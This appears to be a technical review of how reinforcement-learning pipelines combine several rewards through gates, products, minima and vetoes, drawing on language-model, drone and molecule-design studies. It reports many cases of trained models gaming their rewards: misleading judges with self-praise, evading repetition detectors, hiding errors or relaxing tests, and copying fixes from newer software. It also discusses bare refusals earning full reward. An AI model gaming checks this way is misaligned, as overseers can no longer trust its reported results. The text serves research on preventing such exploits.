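With GRPO, the gate left average accuracy unchanged and made long responses more common. It helped only when the researchers standardized each reward separately. The gate therefore matters most when summing the rewards would lead to a collapse. Otherwise, adding a gate may lengthen responses for little or no gain in accuracy.

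### Choosing the reward to trust

A gate works only if it uses the right reward. If the gate were brevity instead of correctness, even correct solutions would score zero when they were long. To choose the gate, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using KL distance per token, and choose the reward that moved the model least. The idea is that exploiting a flawed reward usually requires behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as answering every problem with the same negative number.

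On mathematics and programming, the secondary rewards moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method always selected correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that moves a model only a little may still not match what developers want. For example, a reward model that gives confident-sounding answers higher scores might move a model very little, since many models already write that way. The method also assumes that one reward deserves priority, so it does not cover cases where, say, helpfulness and honesty matter equally.

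The correctness checks in these experiments were reliable, and the secondary rewards were deliberately easy to exploit. This design makes the cause of each collapse clear, but collapse is probably more common here than in ordinary training.

The largest model had 30 billion parameters. With the negative-answer reward and the sum, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%. With the gate instead of the sum, its final accuracy was 71.1%. Using a larger model therefore did not prevent the problem, and a shorter experiment would not have revealed it.

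In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied a pass-or-fail check by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the response. The second model trained alongside the first, so it could learn to recognize new ways of exploiting the reward. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, training on the check alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. Training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with little reward hacking. A pass-or-fail check is meant to stop the model from earning the secondary reward for wrong answers, but here the secondary reward also limited the damage from a faulty check.

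### When requiring every check works

*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports a case where the AND rule beat a sum. The paper trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions. Each prompt came with a checklist, and another model judged whether the response met each item. The table shows how often the trained models met every item.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
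| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All items met (AND) | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of items met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

The test requires a response to meet every item, which favours AND, but rewarding the share of items met still gave the best result in one category. AND also had many successes to reward from the beginning, because the starting model met every item about half the time. This is probably the main difference from the Qwen experiments on brevity, where fewer than 1% of the starting models' responses passed both checks.

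Checklist items also differ from a reward for negative answers, because a good response should meet all of them. Early in training, the model learned to mislead the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added one item that a response fails if it contains such claims, and another that it fails if it is cut off before the end. Under AND, failing either item cancels the whole reward. Adding the two items stopped the exploit.

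### Gates with partial credit

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying a pass-or-fail correctness reward by a length score is equivalent to using a gate that gives length credit only to correct answers. The two methods can differ when the main reward allows partial credit, as when a reward model scores quality from 0 to 1. The gate then needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a response scoring 0.49 gets no length credit and one scoring 0.51 gets all of it, although the difference may be noise, while multiplication changes the credit gradually with the quality score.

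In the paper's tests with a reward model, multiplying kept the task reward as high as ordinary GRPO did and shortened responses. Gates with several different thresholds did worse and made responses too short. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, uses a smoother gate for an AI agent that searches for information. The main reward is F1, which measures how well the answer matches a reference. The agent also receives F1 × σ(F1) times the sum of several secondary scores, including one for supporting the answer with evidence. The agent therefore earns nothing for a completely wrong answer and only a fraction of the secondary credit for a partly correct one.

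## Evidence from reasoning steps, simulated agents and molecule design

One wrong step usually invalidates a mathematical solution, so the lowest step score is a natural measure of the whole solution. The final answer gives an independent check on it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the minimum with a sum in this setting in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a response, on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct.

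Researchers already used the minimum to choose between finished solutions. Using this reward model to select one of 1,024 answers to each problem, mainly by lowest step score, gave the right answer on 62.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, and the most common answer was right 57.4% of the time. But when developers trained on step scores, they normally added them up.

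### Crediting steps by the lowest score

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues instead find the step with the lowest reward and credit that reward to it and to every earlier step, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero, since they can't raise the minimum. The table uses invented scores for a response with a wrong third step and shows each step's credit before training subtracts a baseline.

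| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans the solution | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Makes a wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| States an answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the rewards are summed, the planning step gets the most credit even though the solution fails. A model can get even more reward by planning at length and never calculating anything.

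In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a slightly softened minimum. They multiply each step's reward r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to 1, and then credit steps in the usual way. These weights are the same as the adversary's in Hahami and colleagues' formula, with T in place of β. As T approaches zero, the sum of the weighted rewards approaches the exact minimum. Of three values tested on one model, T = 0.1 gave the best average accuracy, 45.6%, against 42.8% for both 0.01 and 1.

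Three Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the rewards for reasoning steps were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems.

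| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Minimum of step scores | Minimum plus some answer checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on the minimum of the step scores did about as well as training on correct answers, and it took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But the table shows the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't show what happened later. At step 270, the mathematics model's step rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

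Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the design of the process reward model, which scores the steps of a response in order, without information about whether more steps follow. A polite opening contains no mistake, so it scores well. Taking the minimum may add to the problem, because each further step is another chance of a low score.

Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. It also appears to have raised the mathematics model's accuracy by 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from one set of 40 problems, of which the model solved 33 instead of 24. On the other four sets, the average rose by 0.6 points. For the other two models, the checks added 2 to 3 points.

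Answer checks also have flaws. In a run that doubled the weight of the step rewards, the checker began to accept some long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward helped little, because the model learned to reword its repetitions so that the repetition detector missed them.

The collapse under the sum is strong evidence against adding up step scores, but weaker evidence that the minimum is better than other rules. A sum can grow with the number of steps, and Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the minimum's improvement to its narrower range. A mean can't grow this way either, but they did not train on it. The result also depends on the fact that a low step score often marks a real mistake that makes the answer wrong, whereas the lowest score in an ensemble may only be one model's error.

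### Adding a reward for good process

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* that summing step and outcome rewards caused a slower failure. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers by choosing, ordering and trimming shots, and adding sound and transitions. For the step reward, one Gemini model judged each turn of the agent's work. The outcome reward came from automatic comparison with the released trailer, a different Gemini model, or both, depending on the task. They standardized the two rewards separately, then added them with a weight of 0.5 on the step reward.

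The table gives results on 81 tasks from films that the agent had not seen in training. The system cut off any run that used up its budget. "Final edit" is the sound and transitions task, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average.

| Training | Average score | Final edit score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
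| Sum, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Sum, process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The process reward encouraged the agent to look at more frames and to reason and correct itself more. These habits seem to have helped at first. With a fixed weight, the process reward continued to rise after the 30th of 50 updates while the outcome score fell, and the agent often kept gathering evidence until its budget ran out. The fixed-weight sum still beat the outcome reward alone on the final edit. Long runs like these contain both good and bad turns, and a single outcome score doesn't show which are which.

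Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept most of the benefit. This reduction began before the outcome score started to fall, whereas a similar one in Li and colleagues' experiments came too late.

Zhao and colleagues tested neither a product nor a minimum. If a run that delivers nothing has an outcome score of zero, multiplying would remove all its process credit. It would also remove the credit for useful early work on tasks the agent can't yet finish, where the process reward helped most.

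*SAIL-RL* (2025) compares multiplying rewards with adding them when training models to answer questions about images. The reward combined three judgements: whether the model was right to reason at length or answer directly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether its answer was correct. Multiplying them gave accuracies of 49.4%, 63.8% and 66.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 46.1%, 60.7% and 63.8% for adding them. Accuracy was higher even though the product withholds reward from correct answers reached by bad reasoning. This may be because rewarding lucky guesses teaches the model little that works on other questions.

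The gain was larger in *ToolRLA* (2026), which trained agents to call software tools. Adding the parts of the correctness reward instead of multiplying them raised the tool error rate from 15% to 22% and lowered task completion by 8 percentage points. Under the sum, the agent made up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in that tool's parameters well. Correct parameters are useless in a call to the wrong tool, so the product is closer to the true reward here.

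Both comparisons measure only final performance, not what happens as optimization grows stronger. They favour multiplying rewards for tasks where failing one part means failing the whole, which is often not the case for separate goals such as helpfulness and brevity.

### Soft maximin in grid worlds

Maximizing the minimum is also known as maximin. Soft maximin gives extra weight to the worst-served objective without ignoring the rest. In one set of experiments in small grid worlds, the agent learned a separate estimate of long-run value for each objective. A fixed curve then transformed each estimate x before the agent added them:

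- ln(x + 1) if x is positive
- 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

An option worth 3 on one objective and −3 on another scores 1.4 − 19.1 = −17.7, while an option worth 0 on both scores 0. An ordinary sum would give both options a score of 0.

The agent had to deliver bottles without dropping them, walk through doors, or push a box out of its way. One reward favoured finishing quickly, and another penalized side effects such as leaving a door open. A third score, which the agent never received, served as the true reward and subtracted much larger amounts for damage that remained at the end. The table gives this score after training.

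| Task | Sum | Soft maximin | Sum, side-effect penalty × 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

When the rewards were summed, the agent left the doors open because closing them took two more moves and the penalty was too small to justify that. Soft maximin corrected this but mostly failed on the box task, where the agent could save time by pushing the box permanently into a corner.

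The last column suggests that the sum's main problem was its weights. Once the penalty was large enough, the sum did at least as well as soft maximin on nearly every task. Soft maximin needed a smaller correction, since multiplying the penalty by 10 was enough to raise its score on the box task to 40. But soft maximin was also sensitive to scale, and when the penalty was divided by 100, it scored 7.0 on the breakable bottles task, compared with 26.4 for the sum.

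In another test, an agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink, which it collected in different places. When it maximized the sum of its rewards, it collected only one of them to avoid the penalty for moving, much like Armstrong's robot on the left square. Soft maximin led it to collect both. Adding gold as a third resource showed the drawback of too much caution. One version of the rule used 1 − exp(−x) for gains as well as losses, so the value it gave to gains levelled off quickly. When gold was valuable, an agent using that version spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 258 for an agent using the logarithm for gains.

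These rewards were accurate measurements with badly chosen weights. The experiments therefore support soft maximin as a way to trade off objectives when nobody knows the right weights, but they don't test whether it resists errors in a learned reward.

### Multiplied rewards for a drone

Badly chosen weights are also a problem in robotics, where developers train controllers in simulation and then move them to real machines. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, started from an earlier controller for a four-rotor racing drone. That controller's reward summed five components: accurate turning, smooth changes in motor power, low power use, staying within the motors' limits, and not switching a motor off.

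The weights in that sum ranged up to a billion. Commanding one motor a millionth above its limit subtracted 1,000 points from the reward, as much as the drone could ever earn in one step for low power use. The controllers flew smoothly in simulation, but only one of the dozens that the earlier team trained was controllable on the real drone, and even that one made the motors oscillate and heat up. Small changes to the neural network or the simulator could make training fail.

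Mysore and colleagues multiplied the components of their new reward. They report that all the controllers trained with their method flew with much less oscillation, and that the oscillation's peak frequency fell from 330 to about 130 cycles per second. Training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. They also changed the information the controller received and the flight commands it practised on, so these improvements can't all be attributed to multiplying the components.

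In a separate comparison of added and multiplied rewards using three training algorithms, multiplying gave more consistent results, though not better ones in every case. Consistency may matter more than a higher best score to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

The simulator is the proxy here, because a controller can do well in it by relying on details that the real drone doesn't share. Unlike a reward model, though, the simulator gives exact measurements of speed and motor power, so the drone results don't show how a product of rewards behaves when one of them is noisy.

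### Molecules outside the predictors' range

Molecule design is closer to training on reward models, because the scores usually come from models that predict a molecule's properties. Generators exploit these scores too. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a generator rewarded for docking score, an estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein, may add long, flexible carbon chains to its molecules. The chains raise the score by touching more of the protein, but they make the molecule harder to produce and less able to pass through cell membranes. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends including basic chemical constraints in the reward, such as filters for undesirable substructures.

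Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, combined a geometric mean with a different safeguard. They searched for molecules that would block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, while remaining stable in the body and passing through membranes. A separate model predicted each property, and a curve turned each prediction into a desirability v between 0 and 1. With weights w, the reward was

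(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃))

if the molecule was similar enough to the training data of all three models, and zero otherwise. For each model, they measured the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in that model's training data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unlike the correctness gates used for language models, this gate depends on how far a molecule lies from the training data of the models that score it, not on the scores themselves. Suppose an unusual molecule gets desirabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. Multiplying the scores can't detect that one is wrongly high, so their equal-weight geometric mean is still 0.92. With the gate, the reward is zero if the molecule is too far from the training data of even one of the three models.

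The right thresholds are hard to guess because if they are too strict, there may be no molecule that passes all three, and if they are too loose, the gate lets unreliable predictions through. Yoshizawa and colleagues therefore ran the whole search repeatedly with different thresholds to find a combination that kept both the thresholds and the rewards high. They settled on similarity thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for passing through membranes.

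They then repeated the search without the reliability gate. The predicted properties still improved, but the molecules drifted away from the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With the gate, the designs had good predicted properties and contained a ring structure typical of such drugs.

The ungated search is direct evidence that multiplying predicted properties does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Three models trained to predict different properties can all be unreliable on the same strange molecule, so high scores on every property don't show that any of them is right. The study compared no other way of combining the properties, so it doesn't show whether a product does better or worse than a sum. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest that weighted sums may also work.

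The evidence for the gate is also limited, because a search that must stay close to the training data will produce familiar-looking molecules, and nobody made and tested the new ones. Two further tests are more convincing, though neither included an ungated search for comparison. In one, the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, and the gated search produced one of them, gefitinib. In the other, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three data sets, and the search rediscovered several that laboratory measurements had already shown to block EGFR strongly.

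A developer could apply the same idea to reward models by withholding reward from responses unlike those the models learned from. This would address the cause that Gao and colleagues proposed for falling gold scores, and it could catch errors that every member of an ensemble shares. However, it would be harder to do well with text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that even in chemistry, two molecules with nearly the same structure can have very different effects.

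A gate based on similarity might also miss some known exploits. Some replies in Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data were already lists, so the gate might well accept a list even after the model had started to overuse them. Adding reward models would also make the gate harder to pass. When Yoshizawa and colleagues increased the number of properties from 3 to 13, most of the thresholds they could use were low.

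## How training pipelines in use multiply, gate and veto rewards

Developers of released models have published some of the rules they use to combine rewards. OpenAI multiplied two scores when training GPT-5, and Xiaomi multiplied three in part of the training of MiMo-V2.6. Others describe their aim more generally. *GLM-5* (2026) blends fixed rules, reward models and models that write out their judgements, so that each can offset the others' weaknesses.

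These reports show that developers found a rule workable in a large training run, but not that it beat a sum under equally strong optimization, because each pipeline also changed its data, reward models and training methods. Developers also have little reason to publish failed runs. *What Broke & Why* is unusual in disclosing such problems. It lists tests that remove one part of the reward at a time, and reports that one ran out of memory, one is on hold and one has not started.

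### From a switch to a product

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta switched between two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Meta trained them separately because it suspected that learning both goals at once would confuse a single model. Each gave a reply a score between 0 and 1. The combined reward was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe replies or if the safety score was below 0.15
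- the helpfulness score otherwise

Safety therefore acted as a gate for untagged prompts. The table compares the switch with a minimum and a product, using four invented replies to an untagged prompt.

| Safety, helpfulness | Switch | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14, 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.126 |
| 0.16, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.144 |
| 0.14, 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.16, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

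A tiny improvement in safety raises the reward of the helpful reply from 0.14 to 0.90. The same improvement lowers the reward of the unhelpful one, which can't happen under a minimum or a product. The threshold was also unreliable. On Meta's safety test set, 11% of the replies that scored below it were safe, and 45% of the unsafe replies scored above it.

Meta then converted the result with the function log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and standardized it. Meta considered standardizing important for keeping training stable and balancing the reward against the KL penalty. It also checked for overoptimization by scoring replies with a more general reward model. It had found none so far, and suggested that regularly updating the models might be why.

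On tagged prompts, Llama 2's rule gave no credit for helpfulness, so a bare refusal could earn the full reward. OpenAI later tried to make refusals more useful. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiplied a helpfulness score h by a safety score s:

r = h × s

This product is symmetric, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. A safety score of 0 means a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy. The developers multiply the scores so that only a reply that is both helpful and safe can earn a high reward. They count indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, as helpfulness. Otherwise every refusal would have a product near zero.

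The next table uses invented scores for four replies to a request that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Detailed answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

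The product gives the severe violation zero reward, but it ranks the borderline violation above the safe overview. Yuan and colleagues want the model to stay strictly within the policy, and a product achieves this only if even small violations lower the safety score enough.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The first learned when to refuse, and the second learned with the new method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the first's. The reviewers found the second model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first model's in 30%. The share of replies rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the second model. An automatic grader found slightly more violations from the second model when users openly asked for help with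 wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less serious.

This is a careful comparison, but it compares the new method with refusal training rather than with a sum of rewards. The new method also changed the example replies the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be credited to multiplication alone.

### Products and sums in a proof writer

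In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to check mathematical proofs and another to write them. The checker lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the checker's reward was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the checker's score and s is the score from a human expert.

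This reward had a loophole. When a proof was flawed, the checker could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing problems that the proof didn't have. The developers therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied its rating into the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The reward is the product of three terms, each between 0 and 1. The format check acts as a gate, and the product treats the other two terms symmetrically. With the new term, the average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the checker exploiting the meta-verifier.

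The proof writer produces a proof and then assesses its own work. Its reward combines a gate, a weighted sum and a product:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

R_Y is the checker's score for the proof. R_score measures how closely the writer's own score matches R_Y, and R_meta rates the writer's self-assessment. The table compares this rule with multiplying all four terms, assuming that R_meta is 1 for an honest assessment and 0 for a false claim that the proof is perfect.

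| Proof and self-assessment | DeepSeek's rule | Full product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, honest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors, honest | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Minor errors, claims to be perfect | 0.38 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, honest | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, claims to be perfect | 0 | 0 |

Under the full product, a writer that can't solve a problem gains nothing by admitting it. The sum still rewards the admission, which fits the developers' stated aim of rewarding a writer more for admitting errors than for falsely claiming to be correct. Shao and colleagues report no results for other combination rules.

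The pipeline also uses a guarded form of the minimum to label new proofs without human experts. The checker analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem. The proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it only if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. The pipeline discards other proofs or sends them to experts. Under a plain minimum, a single false alarm would lower the label. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

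### Vetoes for known exploits

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. The standard reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. If the critical criterion has a weight of 5 and five easy ones have a weight of 2 each, a response that misses only the critical one still earns 10/15, or 0.67.

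A veto prevents this. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, start from a weighted sum but let failure on a critical criterion cancel the rewards from all the others. They also apply saturation to individual scores. The paper describes both rules in words, without formulas. *CARE* (2026), a later method that cites the paper, writes its own veto as

reward = rubric score × s₁ × … × sₙ

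where each s is 1 if the response passes a check for a particular exploit and 0 if it fails. The product is asymmetric, because the checks can cancel the rubric score but can't raise it.

Huang and colleagues added their veto after early training runs in which the model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving its answers. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, grouped the tricks they found and wrote a rubric against them. Under the published rubric, a response scores zero if it opens by praising the user's question or if it praises itself. To limit false alarms, the instructions exempt remarks such as calling artificial intelligence an interesting field, though "This is a great question" triggers the veto.

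The developers report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training runs, but they give no figures for training without it. The whole training recipe, of which the veto was one part, produced Rubicon-preview. This model scored 5.2 points higher on average than its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, but lost 1.85 points on one of them, IFEval.

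Huang and colleagues also chose not to combine some rewards. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each, and training only on instructions lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They therefore trained on strict instructions first and added creative tasks later.

A veto can also be part of a judge's instructions. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, tells the judge to score answers from 1 to 10. Any answer that contains notes to the judge or claims about its own quality must get a 1, however good it is otherwise. This is simple to set up, but it relies on the judge model to detect the same self-praise that might mislead it.

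The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate judge for programming tasks. This judge checks for reward hacking only in programs that have passed the tests, and programs it identifies as successful hacks get no reward. It can mistakenly cancel a deserved reward or let a hack through, but it can't reward a program that failed the tests. Other judges examine tasks that no attempt solved to check whether the task was hard or the tests were faulty.

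Vetoes of this kind cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how its developers update the criteria. A model searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects and drafts new criteria, which human experts review. The developers activate a criterion only when many answers violate it, and retire it once violations have almost stopped. Retiring criteria keeps the rubric short, but an exploit could return once nothing penalizes it.

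### Gates on tests and files

Programming offers a natural gate, because a program either passes its tests or does not. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) first trains a small model on the share of tests that each program passes. In a second stage, it adds a reward for efficient algorithms, but only for programs that pass every test:

- some tests failed: R_format + R_correctness
- all tests passed: R_format + R_correctness + R_time

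This gate keeps partial credit for partly correct programs, unlike the all-pass rule in the earlier experiments. The second stage uses only problems on which one to five of eight attempts were efficient enough, so there is nearly always something to reward. During this stage, the efficiency reward rose substantially and correctness kept improving modestly. The developers did not report a run without the gate.

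Xiaomi multiplied rewards on a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters whose reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. On programming tasks that the model already solved often, the reward was

R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh

R_test is the gate, equal to 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A grading model supplies the other two scores, S_sol for the quality of the code and S_beh for how carefully the model worked. Xiaomi defines these two scores but doesn't give their range. Swapping them leaves the product unchanged. Xiaomi multiplies the scores so that failed attempts still earn nothing, while successful ones can earn different amounts. Even if all 16 attempts at a task pass, the model can learn from the differences between them.

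A weakness of this product is that a correct but poor program can earn almost as little as one that fails. Suppose three programs pass, with quality scores of (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3), and a fourth fails. The rewards are 0.81, 0.81, 0.09 and 0, with a mean of about 0.43. Training discourages the third program, although it works, because its reward is below the mean.

On its other programming tasks, Xiaomi mainly used a method that avoids this. The method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's pass-or-fail reward, then shifts some of the positive amount from worse successes to better ones. If two of four attempts pass, both start at +0.5. If the grader rates one success half as good as the other, the better one gets about +0.67 and the worse one about +0.33, while the failures stay at −0.5.

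Xiaomi compared training with and without this second method on a smaller version of the model. Without it, responses quickly grew longer and the pass rate was hard to raise further. The model also increasingly used workarounds, such as hiding errors or relaxing checks, to make programs more likely to pass. With the method, the pass rate kept rising until step 52. This shows that grading quality among successful programs helps, but Xiaomi did not test the three-part product in the same way.

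Multiplying a reward by a test result can't help when the model passes the test by cheating. In early runs, MiMo sometimes installed a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and copied the fix. Xiaomi removed such leaks from the training environments, used another AI agent to search for more, and set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, not counting any cheating the grader missed.

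Nanbeige and Xiaomi both chose tasks on which the model already had some success, which reduced the risk that almost no attempt would get past the gate. *What Broke & Why* also warns of this risk.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) compares training with and without a gate. The agents were trained to produce files such as spreadsheets and reports, which a grading model scored against a rubric. Some agents wrote plain text and gave the file a Word extension. The file was invalid, but the grader saw only its text and could still give partial credit. The developers therefore added a gate that multiplied the rubric score by 1 if the file was valid and by 0 if it was not.

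A small Gemma model's training reward improved steadily with the gate. Without it, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the model's choices became much more random. An exploit would normally raise the training reward, so the collapse suggests that training had also become unstable. The comparison supports checking the files, but subtracting a large penalty for invalid ones might have worked as well.

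### A minimum inside a product

*Baichuan-M3* multiplies penalties into the reward for a medical consultation. With a single reward for the whole conversation, a model could raise its score by asking redundant questions. The developers therefore give each exchange its own reward:

R_j = γ_j × R_global

R_global is the reward for the whole consultation. The factor γ_j is 1 if exchange j breaks no rules. Otherwise γ_j is the smallest of the factors for the broken rules. These factors are about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repetition and 0.9 for a mild one such as stiff phrasing. Taking the minimum keeps several small faults from adding up to a large penalty. It also means that improving the phrasing of a repeated question does not raise the reward until the repetition is gone.

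The training method computes advantages as GRPO does, but uses the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards before penalties. If a consultation earns 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a faultless exchange in it gets an advantage of +1, a stiffly phrased one +0.6 and a repetitive one −2.6. The penalty shrinks as R_global shrinks, so faults don't lower the advantage when the whole consultation earns 0.

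For factual accuracy, the developers describe two ways a model can exploit a simple sum of the task reward and a penalty for the share of false claims. The model can pad its answer with true but trivial statements. If 2 of 10 claims are false, adding 10 true ones halves the penalty without correcting anything. The model can also write short, overcautious answers that make few claims. To counter padding, the developers group claims with the same meaning and give more weight to those central to the answer. They also make the penalty's weight depend on the task reward.
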